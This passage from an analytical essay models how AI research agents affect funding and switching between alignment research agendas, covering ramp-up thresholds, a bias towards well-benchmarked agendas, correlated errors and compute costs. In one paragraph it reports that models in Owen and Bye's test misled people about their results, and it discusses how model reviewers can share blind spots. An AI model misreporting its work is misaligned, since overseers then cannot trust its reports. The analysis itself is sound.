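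Until agents also speed up judgement, it limits how much a funder gains from being able to move engineering work easily between agendas. Suppose choosing projects and judging results takes 20% of a researcher's time, and agents make everything else a hundred times faster. The researcher's output then rises 4.8-fold, and it can't rise more than fivefold however fast the agents become. Someone who has just moved to a new agenda may take much longer to choose projects and judge results, or may do it badly.

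### A pull towards established agendas

Agents learn from existing literature, which covers some agendas far more thoroughly than others and contains few recent papers on agent foundations. A model asked for promising alignment projects could easily suggest more work on the topics that literature covers most. Nobody appears to have measured this bias across alignment agendas, but it would be consistent with several of these tests, which found that agents tend to reuse old ideas. Maier also reports that the 936 agents produced few new ideas.

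Individual agents get stuck too. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on one problem often levelled off at very different scores, and that more computing time did not close the gaps. He therefore copied the agent several times at intervals, kept its files but erased its conversation, and continued from whichever copy scored highest. Across 13 long tasks, this raised the average score by 66% compared with a single run using the same amount of computing.

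Erasing an AI agent's conversation and starting new copies with the same tools and evidence is much like asking what a newcomer would do, except that each copy takes seconds to create. A funder cannot erase a human researcher's eight years on one agenda. However, picking the best copy requires a score, and erasing the conversation does not remove what the model learned in training.

Agents may also draw people towards established agendas by making them more productive there. Suppose a year of work on agenda B is worth 1.5 times as much as a year on agenda A. If agents triple a researcher's output on A, where benchmarks exist, but only double it on B, the two become equally valuable. Moving to B then no longer adds value, even though agents have made B easier to learn. If every researcher reasons this way, the field will concentrate on problems with good benchmarks. Each person may be choosing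 correctly, yet hard-to-measure problems may have too few people working on them as the easy-to-measure ones run out.

### When one model works on every agenda

Funders support several agendas so that one mistake does not ruin them all. If the same model does most of the work on each agenda, they could all unintentionally share its mistaken assumptions.

A flaw shared across agendas may only modestly reduce the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose five independent agendas would each have a 20% chance of success without a flaw, and there is a 20% chance that a flaw in the model ruins the work. If the flaw affects each agenda independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If it affects all five or none, the chance is 54%.

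Shared errors do more harm when the model also checks the work. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault in a safety method. Two reviewers whose errors are independent would both miss it 4% of the time, but two copies of a model with the same blind spot would both miss it 20% of the time, so the second copy's review would add little evidence. In alignment, the model may also share the fault researchers are looking for. A model that misleads people about its results, as both models did in Owen and Bye's test, is a poor choice as the only judge of whether another model is honest.

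Agents are unlikely to share all their errors, since Papailiopoulos found large differences between runs of the same agent. But agents with different scores could still share a blind spot. About two-thirds of the 936 agents in the experiment that Maier describes used Claude models, so comparing their mistakes with those of the other third would be informative. No published study seems to have measured correlated errors across research agendas.

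A funder can reduce the risk by using models from several companies, though the models are trained on much of the same text. It can also keep a few human specialists on each agenda who still read the raw results. Part of their value is that they make different mistakes from the models, which is a reason to keep them even after agents outperform them on average.

### Competition for computing time

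If agents do most of the work, whoever allocates computing time decides which agendas advance. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000 among its heaviest users. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days a year, the foundation's forty researchers would use $24 million worth of agents annually. A field of 800 people would use $480 million worth, almost half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. These estimates exclude the chips for their experiments.

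Computing time that is easy to move between projects is also easy to take away. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its researchers quickly found other uses for the chips. An alignment team inside a company therefore competes with every other project that could use the same hardware. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power even after the company had publicly promised it. Specialised researchers are harder to reassign, which protects an unpopular agenda from a sudden change of priorities. An agenda that relied mostly on AI agents would lose much of that protection.

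At present, though, money for computing does not seem to limit open-ended work. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also concludes that computing power was not the bottleneck. The competition should increase as agents learn to use a large budget well.

### How a shorter ramp-up changes the decision to switch

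A researcher with T useful years left who needs r years to ramp up on agenda B should leave agenda A only if B is worth more than T / (T − r) times as much per year. With two years left and a one-year ramp-up, the threshold is 2. If agents cut the ramp-up to three months, the threshold falls to 2 / 1.75, or about 1.14. When exactly one of two equally valuable agendas works, the range of probabilities for B in which researchers should stay on their current agenda shrinks from 33–67% to 47–53%. A researcher on A who thinks B has a 60% chance of being right should then move, although a one-year ramp-up would have justified staying.

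A lasting drop in quality would cancel part of this gain. Suppose agents teach someone the basics of a distant agenda in three months, but that person's output stays at 60% of a specialist's, the weight MATS gives to distant experience. Agents then lower the threshold from 3.33 to 1.14 / 0.60, or 1.90, so B still has to be nearly twice as valuable before the researcher should move. For a neighbouring agenda, with a weight of 0.85, the threshold with agents is 1.34.

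Agents that move easily between agendas also weaken the case for spreading effort at the start. In the two-agenda model, with news at the halfway point and people who lose half their output when they move, the best share of effort to start on A was 83%. If agents did half of the work and lost no output when they moved, the recoverable share would rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the best share on A to 94%. This assumes that agents moved to B are useful without B's specialists. If they need specialists to choose their projects and check their results, the few people who started on B limit how many agents B can use, and the original case for spreading people still holds.

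Finally, the same agents may shorten the time that researchers have left. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The evidence is uncertain because METR had no controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to other work. But if AI progress on all tasks were 1.9 times as fast, two years of useful time would shrink to about 1.05 years, and the threshold with a three-month ramp-up would rise from 1.14 to 1.31. Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of r to T, B would again have to be twice as valuable as A if agents made learning four times faster but also brought the deadline four times closer.
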